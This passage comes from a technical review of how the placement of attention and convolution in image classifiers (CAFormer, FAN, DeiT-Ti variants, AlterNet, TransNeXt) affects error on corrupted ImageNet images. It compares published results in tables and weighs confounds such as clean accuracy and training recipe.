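| B36 (about 100 million) | 84.8% → 85.5% | 46.3 → 42.6 | 85.7% → 86.4% | 48.1 → 42.8 |

CAFormer's mCE is lower by 2.4 to 4.3 points at 224 pixels and by 4.9 to 6.7 at 384. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, it is lower by 2.5 to 3.2 points at 224 pixels and by 3.9 to 5.1 at 384. CAFormer does better in all 16 comparisons, but these are not independent because the networks at the two resolutions share their earlier training. Heinert and colleagues had found a similar advantage for CAFormer, but their two networks may have differed in training data and resolution, which are the same within each comparison here.

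CAFormer also has better clean accuracy than ConvFormer, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which would explain some of its lower corruption error. From ConvFormer-S18 to ConvFormer-S36, clean accuracy rises by 1.1 points and mCE falls by 4.6. At that rate, a ConvFormer with CAFormer-S18's clean accuracy of 83.6% would have an mCE of about 49.2. CAFormer-S18 scores 47.4, so clean accuracy would explain all but about 1.8 points of the original 4.3-point gap in mCE.

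CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-M36 both reach 84.5% clean accuracy, so they can be compared without interpolation. Their mCEs are 44.7 and 46.5, again a difference of 1.8, and this time ConvFormer has nearly 50% more parameters. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, comparison at equal clean accuracy gives CAFormer an advantage of 1.0 to 1.3 points at 224 pixels. No ConvFormer matches the clean accuracy of the largest CAFormers. For the others, late attention seems to lower mCE at this resolution by one or two points more than better clean accuracy alone would.

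At 384 pixels the advantage is larger. CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-B36 both reach 85.7% on clean images, but the CAFormer's mCE is 42.7 and the ConvFormer's is 48.1. Higher resolution lowered mCE for seven of the eight CAFormers and raised it for six of the eight ConvFormers, although clean accuracy rose for all sixteen. The mCE of Swin, which uses attention within windows, also fell by 3.5 to 5.0 points.

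CAFormer's larger lead at 384 pixels may come from the longer reach of attention. At 224 pixels, a 7×7 kernel covers a quarter of the 14×14 map in the third stage. At 384 pixels, the map is 24×24 and the kernel covers about a twelfth of it, while global attention still covers all of it. The lead may also partly reflect an advantage on coarser noise. ImageNet-C images are normally 224 pixels wide, so a test at 384 probably enlarges them, spreading a one-pixel speck of noise over about 1.7 pixels. Robustness to this coarser noise is not quite what ImageNet-C was designed to measure.

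### What the pair leaves open

ConvFormer and CAFormer had different training recipes. ConvFormer was trained with the AdamW optimiser and CAFormer with LAMB, because CAFormer lost a little accuracy with AdamW at the large batch size. In the 224-pixel training on ImageNet alone, the three larger CAFormers also used dropout in the final classifier, which switches off random features during training, and the ConvFormers did not. Both networks used it in the later fine-tuning at 384 pixels. The S18 pair is more closely matched, since neither network used dropout at 224 pixels, but the two still differ in optimiser, learning rate and how often whole blocks are skipped during training.

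Differences like these can affect corruption error. When Bai and colleagues switched a ResNet-50 from SGD, the usual optimiser for convolutional networks, to AdamW, its error on corrupted images rose from 56.9% to 59.3%. AdamW and LAMB are more alike than SGD and AdamW, so the effect here is probably smaller, but it could still account for part of a one- or two-point advantage. Retraining both CAFormer-S18 and ConvFormer-S18 with AdamW and the same smaller batch size would remove most of this doubt.

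The comparison also can't separate the two properties that distinguish attention from convolution, its long reach and its image-dependent weights. RandFormer, a network from the same study, would help because it mixes globally in its last two stages, but with weights that are random, fixed and the same for every image. On clean images, RandFormer-S12 reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for an otherwise equal network whose blocks do not mix positions and 78.0% for one that averages small neighbourhoods. Long reach without suitable weights therefore improved clean accuracy less than local averaging did. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* does not include any of these three networks in its robustness tests.

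The pair also doesn't show which of the two stages matters. *Transformed CNNs* added attention only to the last stage, while CAFormer has it in the last two, with most of its attention blocks in the third. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) compares the stages on clean images. It presents HaloNet, a network with local attention in all four stages and 84.9% accuracy, and replaces the attention with convolution in different stages. Keeping attention only in the last stage gave the fastest network but lowered accuracy by about one point. Convolution in the first two stages and attention in the last two, as in CAFormer, gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. The experiments didn't measure corruption error or any other kind of robustness.

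### Late attention against attention in every stage

CAFormer's advantage over ConvFormer shows that late attention is better than none. The obvious way to check whether it is as good as attention throughout the network is to compare CAFormer with Zhou and colleagues' FAN, which has attention in every block.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 million | 83.6% | 47.4 |
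| FAN-S | 28 million | 82.5% | 47.7 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 million | 84.5% | 44.7 |
| FAN-B | 54 million | 83.6% | 44.4 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 million | 85.2% | 42.6 |
| FAN-L | 81 million | 83.9% | 43.3 |

FAN and CAFormer perform about equally well on corrupted images. FAN loses less accuracy to corruption, since its clean accuracy is about one point lower, while CAFormer has fewer parameters at the larger sizes. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* describes CAFormer as surpassing FAN, but the large margins it cites are on ImageNet-A. FAN also has attention between channels, so early attention between positions may not be why it retains its accuracy well. The table these scores come from also lists an mCE of 34.9 for Robust-ResNet, a purely convolutional network, but that number may be a plain error rate like those of Bai and colleagues.

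Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison between models in their own FAN family. One of these, FAN-Hybrid, has three convolution blocks in each of its first two stages. They report that it is about as robust as the versions with attention throughout, and more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. If so, removing early attention does not reduce robustness or accuracy.

Scores from other papers make this less certain. Guo and colleagues give the base-size FAN-Hybrid an mCE of 46.2, which is worse than FAN-B's 44.4, even though the hybrid has slightly better clean accuracy (83.9% against 83.6%). However, the two mCE scores come from different papers, and differences between test pipelines can produce a gap of this size. This ranking and Zhou and colleagues' could both be right for the metrics and set-ups used.

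Guo and colleagues showed that the behaviour of FAN-Hybrid's late attention layers affects corruption error. They added local averaging before attention and a penalty that makes positions attend to different tokens, which together lowered mCE by more than two points with almost no extra computation. Unlike in the ResNet-RS conversion, the largest benefit was on noise, with corruption error for Gaussian noise falling by 6.25 points.

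The unmodified FAN-Hybrid's results also suggest that late attention still leaves errors on blur high. Its corruption error averages about 39 on the three noise types but about 55 on the four blurs, and glass blur is the worst of all at 64. These scores are already normalized by AlexNet's error on each corruption, so blur is a real weakness of this network. The large gains on blur in *Transformed CNNs* may largely reflect how poorly the original ResNets handled it.

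More recent placement experiments have mostly gone back to using clean images. *MambaVision* (2024) combines attention with layers adapted from Mamba, a model that processes a sequence step by step, and varies the order of the two within a stage. Alternating them gave 81.4% or 81.6% clean accuracy, depending on which came first. Attention in the last quarter of the layers gave 81.9%, and in the last half, 82.3%. This supports placing attention late within a stage, and it suggests that a couple of layers at the very end are not enough. However, these experiments paired attention with Mamba-based layers rather than ordinary convolution, and they did not test corrupted images.

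*Your Attention Matters* (2025) tests corrupted images but varies the type of attention instead of its position. One of its five variants, doubly stochastic attention, evens out the total weight each token receives. This keeps a few tokens from dominating the attention map, the problem Guo and colleagues found under noise. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, this variant kept the largest share of its clean accuracy under every kind of corruption tested. But on CIFAR-100 with fog, ordinary softmax attention did best when only the test images were corrupted, which is the condition closest to ImageNet-C.

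## What happens when attention or convolution is placed early?

ConvFormer and CAFormer both use convolution in their first two stages, so comparing them can't show what attention would do there. Mao and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on early layers. They moved the blocks of a small Transformer between stages and tested each version on ImageNet-C.

### Moving Transformer blocks to larger feature maps

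DeiT-Ti has 12 Transformer blocks, all working on a 14×14 grid of positions. Mao and colleagues built five variants that also have 12 blocks but run some of them on larger or smaller grids, with pooling between stages. They tested each variant on clean images, on ImageNet-C and against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel once, by a small fixed amount, in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

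| Blocks at 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | Compute (billion operations) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 12, 0 (DeiT-Ti) | 1.3 | 72.2% | 22.3% | 71.1 |
| 0, 0, 10, 2 | 1.2 | 74.8% | 24.3% | 66.9 |
| 0, 2, 10, 0 | 1.5 | 73.8% | 22.0% | 76.4 |
| 0, 2, 8, 2 | 1.4 | 76.4% | 22.3% | 71.5 |
| 2, 2, 8, 0 | 3.4 | 73.4% | 17.0% | 76.8 |
| 2, 2, 6, 2 | 3.4 | 76.4% | 17.5% | 71.6 |

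The main text of the paper discusses only the FGSM scores, from which Mao and colleagues conclude that more blocks at high resolution make a network less robust. The ImageNet-C scores are in the appendix. They agree with the FGSM scores on the best and worst layouts, but they put the damage in a different stage. Comparing layouts that differ in the position of just two blocks shows this:

| Two blocks move from 14×14 to | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | mCE |
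|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 (three pairs of layouts) | +2.6 to +3.0 | +0.3 to +2.0 | −4.2 to −5.2 |
| 28×28 (two pairs) | +1.6 | −0.3 and −2.0 | +5.3 and +4.6 |
| 56×56 (two pairs) | −0.4 and 0.0 | −5.0 and −4.8 | +0.4 and +0.1 |

Moving blocks to 28×28 raises corruption error by about five points but has a much smaller effect on accuracy under FGSM attack. Moving another two blocks to 56×56 lowers accuracy under attack by about five points and leaves corruption error almost unchanged. A designer who had only the FGSM scores would therefore wrongly attribute the rise in corruption error to the 56×56 stage.

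Lower clean accuracy can't explain why placing blocks at 28×28 hurts corruption robustness. The layout with 0, 2, 8 and 2 blocks has higher clean accuracy than the one with 0, 0, 10 and 2 (76.4% against 74.8%), yet its mCE is 4.6 points worse. Early blocks appear to help on two other tests. The layout with blocks in all four stages has the best ImageNet-A score of the six, 11.2%, and ties for the best score on ImageNet-R. DeiT-Ti has the lowest ImageNet-A score, 7.3%.

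PVT, a published Transformer that starts with attention on a large grid and shrinks the grid from stage to stage, shows a similar weakness on corrupted images. In Mao and colleagues' tests, PVT-Small and DeiT-S are similar in size and have the same clean accuracy, 79.9%, but PVT-Small has a worse mCE, 66.9 against 54.6. At the largest size, PVT has an mCE of 59.8 and DeiT-B has 48.5, though their clean accuracies are only 0.3 points apart. PVT differs from DeiT in more than its stages, so these gaps are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

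### What else changed with the blocks

The experiment kept the number of blocks constant, but not their size. Blocks at 56×56 have 48 channels, and the channel count doubles at each later stage, reaching 384 at 7×7. A Transformer block with C channels has about 12C² weights, with 4C² in its attention layer and 8C² in its feed-forward layer. Each block therefore has roughly 0.03, 0.11, 0.44 or 1.77 million weights, depending on which of the four stages it is in, from first to last.

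Moving two blocks to 7×7 adds about 2.7 million weights to a network that started with 5.7 million. The extra size could explain why layouts with blocks in the last stage score better. Their mCE also drops no more than their gain in clean accuracy would predict. Between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, mCE falls by about 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At that rate, the 2.6 points gained by moving two of DeiT-Ti's blocks to 7×7 should lower mCE by about 5.6 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

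Smaller model size is a poor explanation for the loss of robustness at 28×28, because moving two blocks there removes only about 0.7 million weights and clean accuracy rises. Having fewer attention heads might explain it instead. Blocks at 28×28 have two heads, versus three at 14×14, and DeiT-Ti's mCE rises to 72.9 with two heads in every block and to 79.5 with one. But the blocks at 56×56 have only one head each, and adding them did almost no further harm.

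More importantly for placement, all six layouts use only Transformer blocks. The experiment shows that a small Transformer does worse on corrupted images when some of its blocks work at 28×28 instead of 14×14, but not that convolution would do better at 28×28. To test that, Mao and colleagues would have had to keep the 28×28 stage and replace its attention with convolution.

### Convolution stages in front of attention

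FAN-Hybrid is the best-documented case of convolution before attention, because Zhou and colleagues tested it beside an all-attention FAN at four sizes. Its six convolution blocks come from ConvNeXt. In this table, the arrows run from the all-attention network to the hybrid:

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Compute (billion operations) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
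| Tiny | 7 → 7 | 1.3 → 3.5 | 79.2% → 80.1% | 57.5% → 57.4% | – |
| Small | 28 → 26 | 5.3 → 6.7 | 82.5% → 83.6% | 64.5% → 64.7% | 47.7 → 47.8 |
| Base | 54 → 50 | 10.4 → 11.3 | 83.6% → 83.9% | 67.0% → 66.4% | 44.4 → 45.2 |
| Large | 81 → 77 | 15.8 → 16.9 | 83.9% → 84.3% | 67.7% → 68.3% | 43.3 → 43.0 |

The hybrids are more accurate on clean images at every size, but their corruption error is about the same. Going from FAN-S to FAN-B raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers mCE by 3.3. The small hybrid is also 1.1 points more accurate than FAN-S on clean images, but its mCE is no better. Early convolution seems to have improved clean accuracy without the robustness that usually comes with it.

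The differences in mCE between FAN and its hybrid are too small to rank the two designs. Guo and colleagues report an mCE of about 46 for the base-size hybrid, nearly a point worse than Zhou and colleagues' own figure of 45.2. This discrepancy for a single model is larger than any of the three differences between FAN and its hybrid. It also accounts for about half of the gap that appeared between the base-size FAN and hybrid when their scores came from different papers.

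These pairs compare early convolution blocks with no blocks at the same resolutions, rather than with early attention on a large grid. The all-attention FAN follows ViT's plain layout and divides the image into 16-pixel patches, so it has no blocks at 56×56 or 28×28. The hybrid adds six convolution blocks at those resolutions, which is why its tiny version needs more than twice the compute.

FAN-Swin comes closer to early attention on a large grid, because it puts FAN blocks into Swin, which has windowed attention in every stage. Zhou and colleagues report an mCE of 54.5 for it, compared with 51.4 for the plain FAN and 53.1 for a ConvNeXt-based version. All three scores are several points worse than those of the final small models, apparently because at least some of these three networks used an earlier form of attention between channels. The ConvNeXt-based version's 1.4-point lead over FAN-Swin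 favours early convolution, but Swin also confines attention to windows in the late stages, so its early stages may not be responsible for the gap.

### Better on noise, worse on pixelation

The similar averages hide a consistent difference between corruption types. Zhou and colleagues give accuracies for each type, from which the hybrid's lead over the all-attention FAN follows (in percentage points):

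| Corruption | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +0.7 | +3.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| shot noise | +1.4 | +3.7 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| impulse noise | +1.1 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| glass blur | −3.1 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| contrast | −0.8 | −3.4 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| pixelation | −8.8 | −2.5 | −4.8 | −3.2 |

The hybrid does better on all three kinds of noise at every size, and worse on glass blur, low contrast and pixelation. The noise result fits with the fact that convolution can also smooth, and with Park and Kim's finding that a ViT's early attention layers did not. Under the simplest argument about noise, in which attention is the main filter and convolution amplifies noise, putting six convolution blocks in front should have made noise more harmful.

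Pixelation and glass blur both destroy fine detail. A network that processes the image at 56×56 can learn to rely on that detail, which may be why the hybrid loses more accuracy under these corruptions. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not obviously account for the losses under the contrast corruption.

Because of this trade-off, the choice of early layers could matter for a particular use even when mCE is equal. Based on these scores, early convolution is the better choice for a camera that produces noisy pictures in poor light, while the all-attention network is better for images that look pixelated after being enlarged from low resolution.

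### Two findings about the stem

The stem is the earliest place a network can use convolution, and two experiments on it seem to contradict each other. In one, Mao and colleagues replaced DeiT-Ti's patchify stem with a convolutional one. Clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.6% and accuracy under FGSM from 22.3% to 23.2%, while mCE fell from 71.1 to 69.2.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, made the opposite change in convolutional networks and also reported an improvement. They started from four variants of ResNet with depthwise convolutions, which differ in how each block orders and widens its layers. They replaced the ResNet stem with patchify stems using patches of 4, 8 or 16 pixels and retrained every network for 300 epochs with DeiT's training recipe. They also tried a convolutional stem made of four 3×3 convolutions, each of which halves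 the grid. This table gives the error on ImageNet-C, in percent:

| Network | ResNet stem | 4-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | Four 3×3 convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 47.7 | 48.8 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 47.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 49.0 |

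With 16-pixel patches, corruption error falls by four to six points in all four networks. Clean accuracy also falls, from 79.7% to 78.5% in ResNet-DW and by up to 2.1 points in the others, so better general accuracy can't be the reason for the lower corruption error.

With 16-pixel patches, the network starts at 14×14 positions instead of 56×56. To end with the same 7×7 map, Wang and colleagues removed the downsampling at the start of stages 2 and 3, so the first three stages all work at 14×14. They also added blocks to stage 3 to keep the compute similar. Switching from the ResNet stem to 16-pixel patches therefore changes the stem and also removes the high-resolution stages.

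The other columns help separate the effects of these changes. Patches of 4 pixels keep the resolution of the ResNet stem, but raise the error by about a point in three networks and lower it slightly in the fourth, so cutting the image into patches does not help by itself. Low resolution is not enough either, because the four 3×3 convolutions reduce the image to 14×14, as 16-pixel patches do, but lower the error by less than two points in two networks and not at all in the other two. The large improvement appears only when a single linear projection turns a large patch directly into features.

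One possible reason is that a linear projection can average over all 256 pixels in a 16×16 patch before any nonlinear function acts on the noise. If the patch weights were all equal, the variance of independent noise would fall to 1/256 of its original value, compared with 1/16 for a 4×4 patch. Stacked convolutions with nonlinear functions between them would be more prone to the error described earlier, where removing negative values turns noise into a constant shift. Wang and colleagues do not give stem results for each corruption type, so it's unclear whether better handling of noise accounts for the improvement.

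On Stylized-ImageNet, where only shape is a reliable clue, ResNet-DW's accuracy rose from 10.6% to 17.0% with 16-pixel patches and to 16.2% with the convolutional stem. The two stems also raised accuracy similarly in the other three networks. Greater reliance on shape is therefore a poor explanation for the advantage of 16-pixel patches on ImageNet-C, because the convolutional stem improves Stylized-ImageNet accuracy nearly as much but helps much less under corruption.

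### Can metric, downsampling or model explain the disagreement?

Mao and colleagues report mCE, while Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-C scores appear to be plain error rates, like those of Bai and colleagues. Judging by DeiT-S's scores on the two scales, one point of error corresponds to roughly 1.3 points of mCE, so Mao and colleagues' improvement from the convolutional stem is about 1.5 points of error. The conversion shrinks the effect but does not reverse it, so the difference in scale does not explain the disagreement.

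Wang and colleagues' main comparison is not the exact reverse of Mao and colleagues', because the ResNet stem and 16-pixel patches shrink the image by different amounts, whereas both DeiT-Ti stems lead to a 14×14 grid. The last two columns of the table are a fairer match for the DeiT-Ti comparison, since both stems there also lead to 14×14. The patchify stem still wins in those columns by roughly four to five points, so the disagreement remains at equal downsampling.

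The remaining possible explanation is that the models differ. A convolutional stem gives DeiT-Ti its only convolutions that combine neighbouring positions, whereas the ResNets have such convolutions in every block and have less to gain from a few more. DeiT-Ti is also much smaller than the ResNets, which need about as much compute as DeiT-S, and the two convolutional stems have different designs. The published results are not enough to tell which of these differences is responsible. In object detection, the benefit of a convolutional stem also depended on the rest of the network, according to Analytics India Magazine's summary of an earlier study of networks built from attention. The stem helped when the detection layers were also convolutional, but made little difference when the rest of the network used attention throughout.

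The contradiction is smaller after allowing for clean accuracy. The convolutional stem raised DeiT-Ti's clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Based on how mCE falls as clean accuracy rises from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S, that gain should have lowered mCE by about 3, but mCE fell by only 1.9. In the ResNets, the convolutional stem beat 16-pixel patches by one to two points on clean images but did worse on corrupted ones. In both families, the convolutional stem is less robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. FAN-Hybrid, which has six early convolution blocks, shows the same pattern.

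Wang and colleagues conclude that patchifying contributes largely to the robustness of ViTs. Their experiments support this for convolutional networks, which became more robust when given large patches. Mao and colleagues tested the claim more directly by removing the patchify stem from a small Transformer, and corruption error fell. The patchify stem therefore can't be the main source of robustness, at least in that model.

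Patch size may also explain part of the stage experiment's result. To start at 28×28 or 56×56 positions, DeiT-Ti needs patches of 8 or 4 pixels instead of 16. In the ResNets, going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raised the error by 2.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3 to 4 points of mCE. That is most of the five-point rise Mao and colleagues saw when they moved blocks to 28×28. But going from 8 to 4 pixels raised the ResNets' error by a similar amount, while the Transformer's mCE barely changed, so patch size does not account for the whole pattern.

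### Attention in the first layers

Mao and colleagues also tried a stem that contains self-attention. The tokens-to-token stem, taken from a network called T2T-ViT, uses attention to combine information from neighbouring pixels before the main Transformer blocks. With the rest of DeiT-Ti unchanged, this gives the closest available comparison between convolution and attention at the very start of a network:

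| DeiT-Ti's stem | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches | 72.2% | 22.3% | 71.1 |
| convolution | 73.6% | 23.2% | 69.2 |
| tokens-to-token (attention) | 74.9% | 25.4% | 69.6 |

The attention stem is 1.3 points better than the convolutional one on clean images, but its mCE is 0.4 points worse. That difference is too small to show that either operator is better on corrupted images. It suggests that early attention gives no special protection, since the higher clean accuracy alone should have lowered mCE by two or three points. The attention stem scores higher than the convolutional one under FGSM, but under a stronger, multi-step attack it scores 4.7% and the convolutional one 6.8%.

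The stem test leaves attention in all 12 later blocks. A direct test of early placement would use self-attention only in the first stages and convolution in the rest, but none of the experiments described here measures the corruption error of such a network. The study that Analytics India Magazine summarises did try this order, and performance fell despite a large increase in parameters. That result concerns ordinary images, and the summary does not mention corrupted ones. It is a reason to doubt that using attention only in the early stages makes a good classifier, but a network can lose clean accuracy and still become more robust, as the ResNets with 16-pixel patches did.

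The compute that attention needs on large feature maps is one reason for the gap in the evidence. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that linear attention could reduce the compute needed to convert a ResNet's early stages to attention. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* makes early attention practical by limiting each position to a neighbourhood of at most 18×18. Either method would complicate a test of placement, because the early layers would use a different kind of attention from the global attention in CAFormer's late stages.

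ConvFormer would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Researchers could replace the convolutions in its first two stages with local attention, leave the last two stages convolutional, and train the original and modified networks with the same recipe. Giving the local attention the same 7×7 reach as ConvFormer's kernels would separate the effect of image-dependent weights from that of longer reach. Comparing the networks' scores on each corruption type would also show whether early attention reverses the trade-off between noise and pixelation seen in FAN-Hybrid.

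## Does alternating convolution and attention do better?

AlterNet spreads a few attention blocks over several stages instead of putting them all at the end of the network. Park and Kim report that it beats ordinary convolutional networks on corrupted images, but they did not compare it with a hybrid with the same number of attention blocks, all placed late. The best evidence for alternation is that a smaller change, adding a convolution to the feed-forward layer of every Transformer block, lowered a small ViT's mCE by six points.

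### Building AlterNet from a ResNet-50

Park and Kim drew three design rules from their measurements of feature variance and their layer removals:

- Starting from the end of a convolutional network, replace every second convolution block with an attention block.
- If a replacement does not improve accuracy, go to the end of an earlier stage and replace the block there instead.
- Use more heads and more channels for attention in later stages.

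Park and Kim applied these rules to a version of ResNet-50 that normalises features before each convolution instead of after it. A ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. They added a block to the last stage to give it an even number, which brings the total to 17.

For CIFAR-100, the last block of stage 4 becomes an attention block, then the second block of the same stage, then the last block of stage 3. Another replacement in stage 3 lowers accuracy, so the next attention block goes to the end of stage 2. That makes four attention blocks. The ImageNet version has six. Following the rules in order gives these patterns, with C for convolution and A for attention:

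| Stage | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C C C | C C C |
| 2 | C C C A | C C C A |
| 3 | C C C C C A | C A C A C A |
| 4 | C A C A | C A C A |

The attention blocks have 6 heads in stage 2, 12 in stage 3 and 24 in stage 4. They use Swin's windowed attention without the shift that moves the window borders from one layer to the next. AlterNet therefore relies on its convolution blocks to carry information between windows.

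AlterNet uses 4×4 attention windows on CIFAR-100. If its first stage keeps the full 32×32 resolution, as ResNets usually do on such small images, the later stages work at 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4. A window then covers a sixteenth of the map in stage 2, a quarter in stage 3 and all of it in stage 4. Attention would therefore be local in the middle of the network and global at the end, so moving an attention block between stages would change how much of the map it attends to at once, as well as its position.

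Park and Kim chose the number of attention blocks by experiment, and they attribute the difference between the two datasets to the shape of the training loss. They measured its curvature with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Large eigenvalues mean the loss curves sharply. Negative ones mean it curves downwards in some direction, which makes training harder. Attention reduced the large eigenvalues but introduced negative ones when training data was scarce. With more data the negative ones largely disappeared, so a network trained on ImageNet can use more attention.

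### What the placement sweep measured

Park and Kim trained a network on CIFAR-100 after each replacement. Attention in the last stage improved accuracy significantly. One attention block at the end of stage 2 also helped, but two or more in stage 3 reduced accuracy.

This sweep measured only clean accuracy. It also added attention in only one order, from the end of the network towards the beginning, so it shows the effect of attention in stage 2 only when later stages already contain some. Attention in stage 3 may hurt only on small datasets, since the ImageNet version seems to have three attention blocks there.

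The gain from attention in stage 2 suggests that purely late placement isn't best for clean images, but the gain may not carry over to corrupted ones. When Mao and colleagues moved two of DeiT-Ti's blocks to an earlier, higher-resolution stage, clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points but mCE worsened by about five points. That network had no convolution blocks around its early attention, so AlterNet might behave differently, but the sweep can't show whether it does.

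### AlterNet on corrupted images

Park and Kim also measured the finished networks' mean accuracy on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They plot the results but give no values, so AlterNet's lead can't be compared with the differences in mCE between other hybrids. They report that AlterNet outperforms convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and is significantly better than ResNet on ImageNet.

The comparison with ResNet is fairly well controlled. Both networks were trained from scratch for 300 epochs with the same optimiser and DeiT-style augmentation. An attention block needs almost the same amount of computation as the convolution block it replaces, and AlterNet trains about 20% faster than the ResNet on CIFAR-100. One remaining difference is the extra block in the last stage. Accuracy on clean images also rose, and without printed scores we can't tell how much of the gain on corrupted images exceeds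 the gain on clean ones.

Comparisons with other attention networks are less informative. Park and Kim find that AlterNet matches Swin's accuracy on ImageNet, but they trained AlterNet themselves and used published weights for Swin. Swin is also a weak baseline for corruption robustness. Mao and colleagues report that Swin-T has better clean accuracy than DeiT-S (81.2% against 79.9%) but a much worse mCE (62.0 against 54.6).

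On CIFAR-100, a plain ViT is a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to alternation. ViT-S has a clean error of 30.4%, whereas PiT-Ti, a smaller Transformer with several stages, has 24.1%, and a ResNet-18 has 22.0%. Park and Kim conclude that most of the ResNet's advantage over ViT comes from its stages rather than from convolution. AlterNet also has stages, which it takes from ResNet, so comparing it with ViT does not isolate the effect of alternation.

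The study does not include a late-only hybrid with as many attention blocks as AlterNet. For CIFAR-100, one could build it by turning all four blocks of stage 4 into attention and leaving the other stages convolutional. If AlterNet did better than this hybrid on CIFAR-100-C, its four attention blocks would be more useful spread out than grouped at the end. A test that takes less work could use networks from the sweep. The version with two attention blocks, both in stage 4, is already a late-only hybrid, and comparing it on CIFAR-100-C with the versions with three and four would show what each earlier block adds under corruption. None of the later papers on alternating designs discussed below retests AlterNet, so its corruption results rest on one study.

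### A convolution inside every feed-forward layer

Alternation can also happen within a Transformer block. Mao and colleagues added a depthwise convolution to DeiT-Ti's feed-forward layers, which otherwise process each position separately, so each of the 12 blocks applies global attention and then a small convolution.

A 3×3 kernel would add only 6,912 weights to each of DeiT-Ti's feed-forward layers, which have 768 hidden channels and already contain about 295,000 weights. Adding it had a larger effect than any other single change in the experiments on DeiT-Ti's layers. This table compares it with two other changes. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack that takes several small steps, whereas FGSM takes one.

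| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 71.1 |
| convolution in the feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 31.9% | 12.7% | 65.0 |
| attention limited to local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 76.9 |
| averaging the patches instead of using a class token | 72.4% | 28.4% | 12.0% | 70.0 |

Better clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in mCE. At the earlier rate of 2.1 points of mCE per point of clean accuracy, a gain of 1.7 points should lower mCE by 3.6 points, but it fell by 6.1. The last row of the table shows again that adversarial scores are a poor substitute for mCE. Averaging the patches gave almost the same accuracy under PGD as the convolution did, but lowered mCE by only 1.1 points.

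Mao and colleagues suggest that the convolution helps by letting neighbouring positions exchange information while preserving attention's long range. It may also give the network information about each patch's position. Convolutions usually pad the edge of the map with zeros, so positions near the edge get different results, which later layers can use to infer location. Position information matters a great deal on corrupted images, since DeiT-Ti's mCE rises from 71.1 to 82.4 without any.

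But DeiT-Ti already has position embeddings, so it had less to gain from a second source of position information. Mao and colleagues also tried replacing the usual embeddings with an input-conditioned position encoding, which computes position information from the features of neighbouring patches. This made mCE slightly worse, at 72.5. Position information alone therefore probably doesn't account for the six-point improvement.

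*TransNeXt* (2023) repeats the test in a different network. It starts from PVT, the multi-stage Transformer that did badly on ImageNet-C in the previous section, and changes it step by step into a new design. These are the steps that bear on convolution, with the mCE after each one:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVT-Tiny | 13.2 million | 75.1% | 79.6 |
| PVTv2-B1 (overlapping patches, convolution in feed-forward layers) | 14.0 million | 78.7% | 62.6 |
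| deeper and thinner | 14.9 million | 80.1% | 55.3 |
| more attention heads | 14.9 million | 80.1% | 55.0 |
| gated feed-forward layers without convolution | 14.8 million | 79.7% | 59.5 |
| gated feed-forward layers with convolution | 14.9 million | 80.9% | 54.6 |

The models in the last two rows differ only in a 3×3 depthwise convolution, which lowers mCE by 4.9 points and raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Judging by how mCE changes with model size in the DeiT and TransNeXt families, the accuracy gain would explain roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points of the drop in mCE. The remaining 1.4 to 2.4 points are about as large as the unexplained part in DeiT-Ti.

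Position information is a more serious confound here. *TransNeXt* attributes the loss from removing convolution to missing position information, because the attention layers at this point had no other position encoding. However, removing the convolution lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing DeiT-Ti's position embeddings lowered it by 3.9. The network probably still got some position information from its overlapping patches, which are also computed by convolution. CvT needed no position embeddings for a similar reason.

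Moving from PVT to PVTv2 lowers mCE by 17 points, the largest change in the table. PVTv2 adds both the feed-forward convolution and overlapping patches, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. It does show that attention on large feature maps need not lead to high corruption error, because PVTv2 has attention in all four stages, as PVT does. PVTv2-B2 has an mCE of 52.6 with 25 million parameters, compared with 66.9 for the similar-sized PVT-Small.

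Depth also affects robustness. Making PVTv2-B1 deeper and thinner, without changing the operators or their placement, lowered mCE by 7.3 points, more than the feed-forward convolution did. Someone comparing two hybrids of different depths could easily mistake this effect for one of placement.

### Do small attention windows hurt?

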